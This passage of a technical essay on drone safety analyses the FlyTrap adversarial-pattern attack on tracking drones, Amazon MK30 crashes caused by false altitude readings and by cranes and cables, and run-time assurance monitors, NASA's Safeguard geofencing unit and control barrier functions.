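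The comparison has another limit, which may make the defences look weaker than they are. The team tested PercepGuard and VOGUES on recorded video with the patterns added by computer, and did not try the adapted patterns on the commercial drones. An attacker would also need to know which check a drone uses, but a company that sells thousands of identical drones can't count on keeping that secret for long. I expect the same weakness in any check that relies only on the same images as the tracker, since whatever misleads one may mislead the other.

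### Making the tracker harder to mislead

Other defences try to repair the neural network itself. Certified defences guarantee mathematically that a limited change to a picture can change the network's output only by a limited amount. Adversarial training includes misleading pictures in the training data so that the network learns to resist them. According to Xie and colleagues, both mostly address networks that give an object the wrong name, and they knew of no version made for trackers. FlyTrap instead causes the tracker to get the object's size wrong while still finding roughly the right place.

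A guaranteed limit on the error in box size would be useful, because the error in distance is proportional to it. If a network's box height were guaranteed to be within 10 per cent of the true height, a drone following from 10 metres would come no closer than about 9. Nobody seems close to providing such a guarantee when an umbrella covers most of the person.

The researchers also considered altering each image before the tracker processes it, but found this ineffective against patterns designed to work under varied conditions. One existing defence that suits trackers cleans each frame in repeated steps, but they judged it too slow for a drone. Speed matters because a tracker searches only near the last box. A person crossing the picture at 1.5 metres a second moves 7.5 centimetres between frames at 20 frames a second but 75 centimetres at two, which may put part of the body outside the search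 area.

DroneXL suggests checking the tracker against satellite positioning, inertial sensors or depth sensors before the drone acts. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors measure the drone's own movement, so they can't show where the person is. They could help if the person carried a phone or beacon that transmitted its position, as someone filming their own bike ride might, but an intruder at a fence won't carry one. A depth sensor measures the distance to the person, which is what the tracker gets wrong.

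### What the manufacturers have said

The researchers informed DJI and HoverAir before publishing. According to *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, DJI confirmed to Military.com that it had received the findings but declined to comment on the uses described "as our products are not intended for military purposes". This does not answer the concern, because a drone that flies at a person is a civil safety problem whoever owns it, and DJI's statement lists public safety among the civilian uses of its drones. The statement did not mention a fix, and the article quotes no response from HoverAir.

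Bell (2026), in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones*, quotes Xie as saying that the use of autonomous drones in public, or for security and police work, "should be reconsidered". The team tested three consumer models and no drone made for police or patrol work, which is too little evidence for so broad a recommendation. The results more directly support a narrower conclusion, that no drone should rely on the size of a bounding box alone to determine how close it may come to a person.

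### A minimum distance from people

Each drone might have kept a safe distance if it had carried a sensor that measured distance without the camera, and had been programmed never to move closer than a fixed limit, whatever the tracker's output. Lidar uses its own light, so a printed pattern should make little difference to the distance it measures. Radar may pass through the fabric and reflect off the person, but this changes the reading by less than a metre.

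Such a rule would probably have prevented most of the approaches in the commercial flights, if the limit suited the drone. A limit of 1.5 metres would have stopped the Neo and the HoverAir, which follow from 2 metres, before they reached the 0.5-metre threshold. A limit of 10 metres would have prevented the Mini 4 Pro's approaches in all six flights that ended within 9 metres. These are calculations, as Xie and colleagues did not test such a rule.

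Neither of the two smaller drones had such a sensor. Coptrz, a drone retailer, states that the Neo does not support obstacle avoidance, and DroneXL reports that the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors. DC Rainmaker's *DJI Mavic 4 Pro vs The Gauntlet* (2025) describes small sports drones of this kind as trying to stay safe by copying the path of the person they follow. This is reasonable behind a cyclist on a clear trail, but it does not protect the drone when it misjudges the person's distance.

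The Mini 4 Pro never came within half a metre of its target. Its obstacle sensors may be the reason, since DJI says they cover all directions, although they rely on cameras. The researchers offer another explanation, that the smaller drones may lack its checks on the state of the tracking. The Mini 4 Pro also started six times as far away, so the tracking box had to shrink to a twenty-fourth of the expected height to bring it to 0.5 metres, compared with a quarter for the other two. The experiment can't separate these causes.

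The Mini 4 Pro's flights show that obstacle avoidance does not guarantee a minimum distance from people. In three flights, the drone went from 12 metres to less than 6 metres away without hitting anything, so there was no collision for a system designed only to prevent collisions to stop.

### Where to start braking

A limit of 10 metres does not mean that the drone can wait until 10 metres to brake. At 5.6 m/s, with a braking rate of 3 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, it needs

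5.6 × 0.2 + 5.6²/(2 × 3) ≈ 6.3 m

to stop. It would have to start braking more than 16 metres away, which is farther than the Mini 4 Pro's starting distance in the experiment. It is simpler to limit the closing speed at every distance. Leaving out the delay, the fastest safe speed at distance d is

v = √(2a·(d − d_min))

where a is the braking rate and d_min the limit. With a 10-metre limit, this allows about 3.5 m/s at 12 metres, 2.4 m/s at 11 metres and nothing at 10. For a small drone with a limit of 1.5 metres, it allows 1.7 m/s at 2 metres. The drone can still follow somebody who walks away, because the rule concerns how fast the gap closes, and not how fast the drone flies.

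The sensor also has to point at the person. If a drone is 5.3 metres above a person's chest and 9 metres from them, the person is about 36 degrees below horizontal, and a narrow beam aimed straight ahead would pass over their head. The sensor could turn with the camera, or measure the distance along the line to the centre of the tracker's box. The second method uses the tracker's direction, which FlyTrap left roughly correct, and replaces its incorrect distance estimate with a measurement.

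A designer might want a limit of 10 metres for people and 2 metres for lamp posts, so that the drone can still get around the site. During tracking, however, the 10-metre limit should apply to whatever lies in the direction of the box, whether or not the drone recognises a person there, because a misleading picture could make a camera-based system classify the person as a lamp post.

Designers must also decide what the drone does when the sensor returns no reading, which can happen because the air ahead is open, the sensor is broken, or a dark, wet surface reflects too little light. If the drone stops only when it measures something too close, it will continue after a missed reading. A stricter rule lets it approach only while the sensor confirms that the person is far enough away, so a missed reading stops it. The drone will then lose distant subjects more often, but that seems acceptable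 for a patrol drone, which can hover and wait for the pilot.

Newer drones have some of the necessary hardware. DJI says the Neo 2, the Neo's successor, can detect and avoid obstacles when tracking from the front or sides, and DJI's *Online Customer Service* lists a forward-facing lidar among the drone's sensors. The FlyTrap team did not test that model. Whether it would stop depends on whether, and at what distance, its software lets the lidar override the tracker, which the sensor list doesn't show.

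### Cheaper ways to keep away

A drone that flies well above a person can check the tracker without any new sensor. If it is a height h above the person's chest and its camera points down at an angle α, the distance is

d = h/sin α

If the drone is at a height of 6 metres and its camera points down at 30 degrees, the person is 12 metres away. If the tracker's box suddenly shrinks by half, its size implies a distance of 24 metres, but at that distance the camera would have to point down at only about 14 degrees. The two estimates therefore disagree before the drone has moved. The check is less reliable on sloping ground and at low height. When the camera is only a metre above the person's chest, an error of one degree changes an estimate of 10 metres to about 8.5 or 12.1, and at chest height the angle is useless for estimating distance.

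A fixed minimum flying height is cruder but may be even better for a patrol. A drone can't be closer to a person than the difference in height between them, so one that must stay 15 metres up can't come within about 13 metres of somebody on level ground. The Mini 4 Pro descended as it approached. This rule would have stopped the descent but not the forward movement, so the drone might have ended up hovering directly above the person, where it could fall on them if a motor failed. The height rule therefore also needs a horizontal limit.

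No rule about the drone's movement can stop a person from walking towards it. A person walking at 1.5 m/s closes the distance from 12 to 10 metres in less than two seconds. The drone could back away, but that would give the person some control over its course, and a drone without rear sensors might reverse into a tree. Climbing is usually safer in the open. Under a roof or a bridge, it may be best to stop and let the person approach.

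A minimum distance also hardly restricts a patrol drone, which rarely needs to be close to its target. Xie and colleagues mention a Skydio police drone with a 65-times zoom that can read a number plate from about 250 metres. A consumer drone that films its owner from 2 metres can only have a much smaller margin, so its safety has to depend more on its low weight.

A tracker that resists patterns would also help people who spy with drones to follow their targets more reliably. *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (Magill, 2026) reports that Alfred Chen, one of the research leaders, cited many news stories about people using drones to spy on women. By contrast, a minimum distance that the operator cannot switch off would protect the person below from being hit, whether the drone belongs to a police force or a stalker.

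## Amazon's MK30: false altitude and a crane that was not avoided

In December 2024, two of Amazon's delivery drones crashed because of a false reading of their distance to the ground. Their software registered a landing while they were still high in the air and switched off the motors. Nobody caused the error deliberately, unlike in the FlyTrap experiments, where an umbrella gave drones a false distance to a person.

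Both drones were MK30s, the model Amazon's Prime Air delivery service began flying for customers in November 2024. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises on wings, and drops parcels of up to 5 pounds from about 13 feet (4 metres). It weighs up to 82 pounds (37 kilograms), more than 18 times as much as the 2-kilogram patrol drone in the earlier example.

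### Motors off at 66 metres

Two of Amazon's MK30 drones collided in September 2024 at its test range in Pendleton, Oregon, during tests of flight with a failed motor. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries Bloomberg's reporting, describes two crashes there on 16 December. Shortly before 10 a.m., a drone dropped a parcel at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 metres), it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet (56 metres) above a taxiway.

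Nobody was hurt. Ignoring air resistance, an object takes 3.7 seconds to fall 66 metres and hits the ground at 36 m/s. A drone near the MK30's maximum weight would hit with more than 20,000 joules of kinetic energy, compared with almost 590 for the patrol drone falling from 30 metres.

The MK30 measured its height with lidar. According to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documents that Bloomberg reviewed, faulty lidar readings made the software treat the drones as landed. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* quotes the NTSB's probable cause for one of the two crashes: "An improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight.

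A drone has to detect when it has landed so that it can turn off its motors. If they keep running, the outer loop goes on correcting small position errors and may tilt the drone against the ground until it tips over. But landing detection is a yes-or-no decision, and a false yes in flight is unusually dangerous because it shuts off the motors, leaving neither loop able to control the drone. In the earlier cases, a false reading moved the drone the wrong way, but the inner loop still kept it level.

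### The disagreement about rain

Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying through light rain and that the NTSB had found the software update made the lidar more easily confused by rain. But FLYING reported that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day.

The probable cause does not mention rain. RecallCheck's entry gives the weather as visual meteorological conditions (VMC), but VMC depends on visibility and distance from cloud, so it doesn't rule out light rain. Both accounts might be partly right. Weather entries in NTSB reports can come from a nearby station rather than the crash site. For a later MK30 crash at Pendleton, the station was a nautical mile away and the observation was made 20 minutes after the crash. A light shower could pass over a test range without appearing in such an entry, but there is no evidence that one did.

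The NTSB established that the software update caused a false altitude, but the conflict over whether rain triggered it remains unresolved, so it is unclear when the fault could recur. If rain was necessary, the update might have passed every test in dry weather. Otherwise, ordinary test flights were more likely to find the fault, as these did.

### The missing switches

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had lidar too, as well as two squat switches, which are metal prongs on its underside that push in under the aircraft's weight. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the MK27's software confirmed a landing if two of its three sensors agreed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30.

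Under the reported rule, a false lidar reading would not have been enough to stop the motors. At least one switch would also have had to be wrong. If each switch wrongly reads "pressed" once in 1,000 flights, independently of the other, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.999² ≈ 0.002

and a drone with a completely misled lidar would keep its motors running 998 times out of 1,000. If all three sensors have the same small chance p of a false landing signal, the vote fails with probability

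3p² − 2p³

which for p = 0.001 is about three in a million, instead of one in 1,000 for a single sensor.

Voting protects much less against a single cause that makes several sensors fail together. Mud or ice could jam both switches, and they would then outvote a correct lidar at any height. Software can easily catch this particular fault, because both switches should spring out after take-off. If one stays in, the software can leave it out of the vote.

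The best voting rule depends on which mistake does more harm. In the earlier example of a camera and a radar, braking when either one detected an obstacle was usually better, since an unnecessary stop does little harm. Requiring every sensor to agree is safer when the decision is whether to cut the motors. The drone will then sometimes fail to detect that it has landed and leave its propellers turning for a few extra seconds, which matters little on a fenced pad. The MK27's designers had more reason to compromise, because they wanted it to be able to land in customers' gardens, near people and pets. The MK30 drops its parcels from the air, and one of Bloomberg's sources suggested that this change might explain why Amazon removed the switches. Amazon has not given a reason.

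### Amazon's reply

Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, and that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessor and met US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requirements. She also told the New York Post that the company now used "multiple sensor inputs" to keep false readings from causing crashes, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*.

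Kudrna is right that nobody can rerun the flights with switches fitted. The update might also have changed the voting rule, or the switches might have introduced other faults. But if Bloomberg's source described the MK27 correctly, that drone's software had a defence against this error. Amazon has since added more sensor inputs to the MK30, which also suggests that its software had relied too much on the lidar. Kudrna declined to explain how the new system works, so outsiders can't judge whether its inputs are independent. Two optical sensors, for example, might both fail in the same dust.

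A drone can replace a squat switch without adding any hardware, because its accelerometers register the thrust in a hover. If the software briefly reduces thrust by a fifth, the reading drops from 9.8 to about 7.8 m/s². On the ground, the pad takes up the missing force and the reading stays at 9.8. If the test lasts 0.3 seconds, an airborne drone sinks by

½ × 0.2 × 9.8 × 0.3² ≈ 0.09 m

or 9 centimetres. Neither rain nor dust in front of a lidar affects the result. A barometer could have caught the Pendleton error even more simply, since air pressure at 66 metres is nearly 8 hectopascals lower than at the ground, much more than the weather usually changes it during a short flight. It could not tell the last half-metre from a landing, but at that height a false landing does little damage.

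Other faults can switch off the motors in flight. AAIB (2025), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a Phoenix Wings Orca drone that took off while a second pilot's hand controller was still set to "disarm". When the drone came within range of that controller, a software bug let this setting cut power to the motors. The drone stalled and fell from 60 metres, and the same event disabled its emergency parachute. Checking for signs of flight before any motor shutdown would guard against a wrong command as well as a wrong altitude, but the check would need an exception for deliberate emergency termination.

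Amazon paused its customer deliveries on 17 January 2025, a month after the Pendleton crashes. A spokesperson told Chain Store Age (2025) that the crashes were not the primary reason for the pause. The company later said that dust around its Phoenix-area base could, in "extremely rare cases", produce inaccurate altitude data. The FAA approved Amazon's updates, including changes to the altitude system, on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April. The dust in Arizona and the software fault in Oregon both affected the drone's altitude measurement.

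### An emergency landing onto a cart

Amazon kept testing during the pause, and on 21 February 2025 it tried out a fallback mode called Safe Contingent Land at Pendleton. According to FLYING, an MK30 starts this manoeuvre when it meets unexpected weather, obstacles or air traffic, or, rarely, after several systems fail. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception system to look for a clear place to land.

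According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, Amazon's staff deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area for the test. While the MK30 hovered there after a delivery, an employee flew another drone above it. The MK30 detected that drone and descended, as intended, but struck the cart on the way down and came to a stop on the ground beside it. It then made an unplanned vertical ascent, began to oscillate and descended into the ground, damaging its fuselage and upper wing struts. Amazon reported no mechanical fault before the accident.

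The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. It did not explain whether the software failed to detect the cart, detected it but misjudged the gap, or gave too much priority to moving away from the aircraft above, though each fault would need a different fix.

The second ascent is also unexplained. The software may not have registered the landing, perhaps because the drone touched down awkwardly after hitting the cart. That would be the opposite of the December error, and any rule that makes the software less likely to falsely detect a landing tends to make it more likely to miss a real one. A missed landing does little harm on a flat pad, but a drone tilted against a cart may try to correct its position and take off again.

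A fallback mode needs sensors that still work after the fault that triggers it. Fog can trigger an emergency landing and also hide the ground, and a drone whose cameras have failed has the same difficulty. For a patrol, an operator can choose small landing areas in advance and keep carts, vehicles and people out of them. The drone can then land there using satellite positioning, without having to judge an unfamiliar surface. This only works if the areas stay clear, and a loading yard that is empty at midnight may fill up with lorries at five.

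### The crane at Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s flew into the same crane in Tolleson, near Phoenix, nine minutes apart. The NTSB's accounts, reproduced in Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025), contain enough information for a detailed timeline.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives at a building site about 1.25 miles (2 km) from Amazon's base |
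| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crews scan the area from a rooftop and find no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | The crane's crew raises it |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone begins its departure climb |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet (46 m) west of the crane, at about 200 feet (61 m) above ground |
| 09:49 | The crane operator feels an impact |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone begins its departure climb |
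| 09:58:04 | The second drone starts to descend from about 200 feet |
| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet (49 m) east of the crane, at about 60 feet (18 m) |

The crane operator stopped work after the first impact and was still assessing the strike when the second drone hit. Nobody was injured, but a battery fire broke out. An inspection of the crane found paint from the drones but no structural damage.

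The crane stood in the drones' flight path. Their route was 200 feet up, and the operator estimated the top of the boom at 197.3 feet, a gap of less than a metre, which is within the likely error of either figure. The operator estimated that the drones struck lower down, at 150 to 165 feet. At a cruising speed of 30 m/s, the first drone was about a second and a half from the crane when its data stopped. It would have had to descend at 7 to 10 m/s to hit the crane at that height, so the estimated strike height may be too low, or the drone may have dropped sharply at the last moment.

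### What the drones may have detected

The NTSB's factual account does not establish whether either drone detected the crane. The cameras may have missed it, the software may have rejected a detection as false, or Amazon may not have designed the system to avoid such an object at cruising speed. NTSB Reports, an independent search site for the agency's records, lists daylight, calm wind, no cloud ceiling and 10 miles of visibility, so fog and darkness were not to blame.

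According to the flight data, the first drone was still at its planned height and heading east when it was 46 metres from the crane. With an upward acceleration of 3 m/s², it could have climbed only about 3.4 metres in the remaining second and a half. To have a good chance of working, an avoidance manoeuvre should therefore have begun earlier, but the recorded track shows no sign of one.

The second drone lost 145 feet (44 metres) in four seconds, about a second longer than a free fall from that height would take. Contact ended on the far side of the crane, so the data fit a damaged aircraft falling after the impact, but they also fit a descent that began just before the impact.

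Detecting a crane from a fast drone is hard. A drone flying at 30 m/s that can slow down at 3 m/s² needs 150 metres to stop. With the stereo cameras from the earlier example, for which Z = 70/d, an object at that distance has a disparity of less than half a pixel, and a boom a metre wide would cover fewer than five pixels. Climbing 10 metres to pass over the crane takes about 77 metres of forward flight, but the disparity at that distance is still under one pixel. The MK30's cameras may be much better than these, or farther apart. Even so, these limits may explain why an operator of fast drones would want to know where the cranes are before take-off.

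Amazon said after an internal review that it was confident there had been no issue with the drones or the technology behind them. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) quoted the company as having completed the review by the following day. The claim may be correct if it means that nothing broke and the software ran as designed, but then the design could not protect a drone from a crane on a clear morning. CNN reports that Amazon advertises the MK30 as having a "best-in-class perception system to detect and avoid obstacles". Amazon's examples of unmapped objects are trampolines and clotheslines, which a drone encounters at low speed near the end of a delivery.

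In August 2026, the NTSB's entry for the first drone was still a factual report with no probable cause.

### How long a map stays true

Amazon's crews scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and at about midday. During the morning scan the crane was on site but still lowered, and from a rooftop 2 kilometres away it was probably no more noticeable than any other lorry. The crane had been up for roughly two hours when the first drone hit it. Without the crashes, it could have stood on the route for another two hours before the next scan.

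If obstacles appear at random times, each one goes unnoticed for, on average, half the time between inspections. A patrol operator who inspects the route every 12 hours and flies it every hour would send a drone past an unknown crane about six times before the next inspection. Halving the interval would halve the number of these flights but not eliminate them. Amazon responded to the collisions by adding inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes, which should help, but it has not said how often it does them.

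Asking about tall structures before they go up may work better than looking for them afterward. Contractors usually book a crane in advance, so the manager of a fenced site can require them to report its date, position and greatest possible height before anyone raises it. The greatest height matters because crews can extend a boom during the day. The Tolleson crane could reach 300 feet, which was 100 feet above the drones' route. If airspace rules permit, a patrol drone's return height should be above the crane's greatest possible height.

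A patrol drone also flies slowly enough to stop within a few metres, so its cameras have a good chance of spotting an obstacle that a delivery drone would detect too late. The map matters most when the cameras fail. An operator could give each route an expiry time, such as 12 hours after the last flight on which the cameras worked and the path was clear. After that, a drone without working cameras should not fly the route. The first flight of the evening could follow the route slowly before dark, partly to renew the map.

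### Cables and buildings

Maps rarely include the thin cables that hang over yards. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed after a delivery. The drone damaged its propellers and made a Safe Contingent Landing. The FAA opened an inquiry, but the NTSB decided the event did not meet its threshold for an investigation.

A similar accident in Huntington Woods, Michigan, on 20 November 2026 ended worse. After leaving a bottle of shampoo in a garden, the drone rose into a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on a neighbour's garage. The customer told a local television station that he had noticed the drone was under a wire before it climbed. The FAA's preliminary report, quoted by Mint, says the drone became entangled in power lines. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the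 FAA and the NTSB are investigating. Neither has established a cause.

The February 2025 test showed that an MK30 could detect a drone above it, but a cable is a much smaller target. To a camera with a focal length of 700 pixels, a drone 30 centimetres wide covers 21 pixels from 10 metres away, while a cable 1 centimetre thick covers less than one. An easy precaution is for the drone to climb through the same column of air it came down through, because it hit nothing on the way down. A patrol drone that descends to inspect a gate can do the same if its position estimate is accurate to within about a metre. There is no public account of how the MK30 chose its path in either accident.

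The cause of a crash in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026 is also unknown. In *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*, Ryan reports that a resident filmed an MK30 moving slowly towards the building before pieces fell off and it crashed below. Damage to the building was minimal, and Amazon said it was investigating. The slow approach could point to a positioning error, a failure to detect the wall or something else.

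Amazon calls such incidents extremely rare and says it flies nearly 6,000 deliveries a day. At that volume, even one crash per 500,000 flights would mean a crash about every 12 weeks.

### Grounding the fleet after one loss

At Tolleson, the second drone departed 7 minutes and 22 seconds after the last data from the first. A person or a simple program could have prevented the second drone's collision just by keeping it at the base. It is not publicly known when Amazon's staff noticed that the first drone was missing. The company paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and said they would resume the day after.

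The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots in the United States, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. The two drones had the same design, followed much the same route and depended on the same morning scan, so a fault in any of these could affect both.

A rough calculation shows how much an unexplained loss should change an operator's estimate of the risk. Suppose a drone normally crashes once in 100,000 flights, and that after one disappears, there is a one-in-five chance that the cause is still there and would bring down the next drone on the route. The next flight is then about 20,000 times as risky as usual. If the chance is only one in 50, the flight is still about 2,000 times as risky, in exchange for delivering a parcel a few minutes sooner.

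Waiting until a drone is overdue would often be too slow. A flight to the edge of the MK30's 7.5-mile range takes almost seven minutes each way, so the operator might not miss a drone until a second had already followed it. Lost contact is a faster signal, but radio links also drop for harmless reasons. An operator could hold all take-offs after a minute without contact, resume them if the drone reappears, and keep the fleet on the ground if it doesn't. The one-minute limit is a judgement, since a longer wait causes fewer false alarms but gives another drone more time to leave.

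Drones already in the air are a harder problem. At Tolleson, diverting them away from where the first one vanished would have made sense. At Pendleton, ordering every drone to land would have been dangerous because landing triggered the fault. An operator who doesn't know the cause can land the drones one at a time in an empty area away from people, and let the rest hover for as long as their batteries allow.

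Software updates need the same caution. A patrol company can install an update on one drone and fly it over empty ground for a week, including in rain, while the others keep the old version. Any new fault would then affect only that drone. The company will still sometimes have to ground them all, and an intruder who knows the grounding rule could bring down one drone to stop the whole patrol. The site therefore needs guards or fixed cameras that can take over at short notice.

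## Safety monitors that take over steering

A safety monitor is meant to prevent a crash by taking over the steering in flight. Engineers call this design run-time assurance. A complex controller flies the drone most of the time, and a much simpler program, which engineers can test thoroughly, takes control when the drone is about to leave safe limits.

Traditionally, developers show before the first flight that every part of the software works correctly. That is realistic for a program that compares a height with a limit, but not for a neural network such as DroNet, because nobody can check its steering for every possible picture. The alternative is to protect a high-performance controller with a simple, dependable one. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, trace this approach to a 1998 proposal called the simplex architecture.

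### How control passes to the backup

The standards organisation ASTM covers this design in F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which divides the system into a complex function, an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions.

Suppose a neural network, the complex function, steers the patrol drone, which must not cross a fence to the east. The network commands a flight east at 5 m/s. The input manager checks the sensor data for impossible values, such as a heading of 400 degrees, which it rejects, and for readings that contradict one another. The safety monitor uses the checked data to compare the drone's position and speed with a threshold. If the drone crosses the threshold, the monitor sets the switch to a recovery function, here a short program that brakes and hovers. The switch passes on commands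 from only one source at a time. Once the drone is back inside the threshold, the monitor can return control to the network.

The threshold has to lie well inside the fence, because detection, switching and braking all take time. If the first two take 0.5 seconds and the drone brakes at 3 m/s², it travels

5 × 0.5 + 5²/(2 × 3) ≈ 6.7 m

before it stops. With a possible position error of 2 metres, the monitor has to intervene at least 8.7 metres from the fence. ASTM requires designers to account for the whole delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

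In an ordinary flight, the drone never reaches the threshold. If it does, the backup may bring the drone back and return control to the network, or keep control for the rest of the flight because the network keeps steering the same dangerous course. The backup can also fail. A drone with a top speed of 12 m/s will be blown across the fence by a 15 m/s gale, however early the monitor reacts.

Control can also pass back and forth too often between the network and the monitor. If the network regains control 8.7 metres from the fence and immediately turns east again, the monitor has to step back in. ASTM tells designers to prevent this "chattering". One way is for the monitor to take control at 8.7 metres from the fence and return it only at 12 metres.

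The monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet the safety level that the network would otherwise have to meet. A manufacturer can then improve the network without repeating most of the certification work. This arrangement might have helped at Pendleton, where a software update caused the false altitude, but only if the landing check had been in the protected part and the update had not changed it. ASTM also warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function.

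A person can be either the backup or the complex function it takes over from. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft with a neural-network controller and a human safety pilot as the backup. In the ground-collision system on the US Air Force's F-16s, the pilot is the complex function. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot takes over, then returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear.

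### What the monitor covers

The system protects the drone only where the monitor can detect the problem and a backup can deal with it. ASTM calls this region the coverage. Designers have to calculate it and keep the drone inside it. The patrol drone's coverage has some obvious gaps.

| Situation | Can the monitor detect it? | Can a backup deal with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Glare in the open | Yes, the images are unusable | Yes, by hovering on satellite positioning |
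| Fog under a bridge | Yes, the images have too few features | Only by landing, if the ground is clear |
| Mist drifting across the picture under a bridge | No, the false readings agree | Perhaps by landing, but nothing triggers it |
| Wind faster than the drone can fly | Yes | No |

Designers can close a gap by adding a monitor or a backup, or they can forbid flights where the gap exists. For a security company, moving the route away from the bridge may be the cheapest solution.

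### NASA's Safeguard

Safeguard is a separate unit that monitors a drone's position and can end its flight without relying on the autopilot. *SAFEGUARD* (Young, Dill and colleagues, 2017) describes how NASA's Langley Research Center developed and tested the unit. Before a flight, the operator loads one area the drone must stay inside and any number of areas it must stay out of.

Each area has three boundaries. The hard boundary is the one the drone must never cross. The terminate boundary lies inside it, by the greatest distance the drone could travel after Safeguard ends the flight. The warning boundary is farther in again, by a factor that the operator sets. If termination means cutting the power, a drone at height h and speed v travels roughly

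s = v·√(2h/g)

before it hits the ground, ignoring air resistance and delays. The table gives this distance for a drone at 30 metres, with a factor of 1.5 for the warning.

| Speed towards the boundary | Terminate | Warn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 5 m before | 7 m before |
| 6 m/s | 15 m before | 22 m before |
| 8 m/s | 20 m before | 30 m before |

Both boundaries move as the drone's speed changes. A fixed margin would have to be wide enough for the fastest flight, so it would keep a slow drone needlessly far from the fence.

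In one series of tests, Young and colleagues flew a drone back and forth across a boundary with Safeguard disconnected from the controls, so that it only produced signals. They found no false alarms and no missed detections, but even 100 crossings without an error would not rule out a true error rate of about 3 per cent.

In another test, the drone flew at 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres towards a closed zone above a road junction. Safeguard issued a warning, and the drone stopped and backed away. It then resumed its flight plan and approached the junction twice more, backing away each time. The drone stayed out of the zone but made no progress, and a patrol drone that did this would drain its battery. After the first or second attempt, the software should choose another route or send the drone home.

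The researchers then simulated a failed autopilot that did not respond to the warning. At the terminate boundary, Safeguard triggered a landing, and the drone came down outside the closed zone. They chose a landing to avoid wrecking the drone, but a powered landing needs a working flight controller, which a real failure might have disabled. Safeguard's design therefore allows for a separate mechanism that cuts the power or opens a parachute. NASA (2020) reports that researchers later terminated the flights of two drones to measure how they fell.

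Mathematical proofs support the software that decides whether the drone has crossed a boundary, and the software checks this in two ways. One method draws a line outwards from the drone and counts how many edges of the area it crosses; an odd number means the drone is inside. The other counts how many times the boundary winds around the drone. Using both methods protects against a programming error, but they rely on the same position, so a false position can make both wrong. The boundary data must also be correct, as the Orlando accident in the next section shows.

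### A speed limit that allows for error

Safeguard leaves the autopilot alone until the drone crosses a line. A control barrier function instead corrects the steering continuously, and by as little as possible. Engineers first define a quantity h that is positive when the drone is safe, such as its distance d from a fence. The software then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h

where γ is a constant. If the drone approaches the fence at speed v, the distance shrinks at that rate, so the rule becomes

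v ≤ γ·d

With γ at 0.5 per second, a drone 18 metres from the fence may approach it at up to 9 m/s. At 2 metres, the limit is 1 m/s. In theory the drone never reaches the fence, because the limit falls to zero as the distance does. If the autopilot requests a speed below the limit, the software passes the command on unchanged.

The rule needs the true distance, but the drone has only an estimate. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, added a margin for the greatest possible error ε. If x̂ is the estimated state and u the command, their condition has the form

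dh/dt(x̂, u) − ε·(A + B·|u|) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Here α is an increasing function, which in the fence example is multiplication by γ. A and B measure how much a small error in the state can change the other terms. B matters when the effect of a command is uncertain. For example, a drone told to fly along the fence at 4 m/s with a heading error of 30 degrees approaches the fence at 2 m/s, and a stronger command would make it approach faster.

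For a drone that flies straight towards a fence and can set its speed directly, A equals γ and B is zero. The condition then reduces to

v ≤ γ·(d̂ − ε)

where d̂ is the estimated distance. If the estimate is 20 metres and the error at most 2 metres, the drone is at least 18 metres away, and the cap is 0.5 × 18 = 9 m/s.

After the drone loses its position source, its possible position error grows by 0.0428·t² metres in t seconds, assuming the half-degree tilt error from the earlier patrol example. The table assumes the drone's estimated distance from the fence stays at 20 metres.

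| Time without a position | Greatest error | Speed cap towards the fence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 2.0 m | 9.0 m/s |
| 5 s | 3.1 m | 8.5 m/s |
| 10 s | 6.3 m | 6.9 m/s |
| 15 s | 11.6 m | 4.2 m/s |
| 20 s | 19.1 m | 0.4 m/s |

The cap reaches zero after about 20 seconds. The velocity estimate also drifts by 0.086 m/s every second, so a careful designer would subtract that drift too, bringing the cap to zero between 18 and 19 seconds.

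Beyond that point the cap is negative, so the drone must move away from the fence. If a second fence stands 20 metres away on the other side, no speed satisfies both rules. Dean and colleagues note that engineers often let the software break the rule slightly, at a heavy penalty in the calculation, so that it always finds a command, though the guarantee is then no longer strict.

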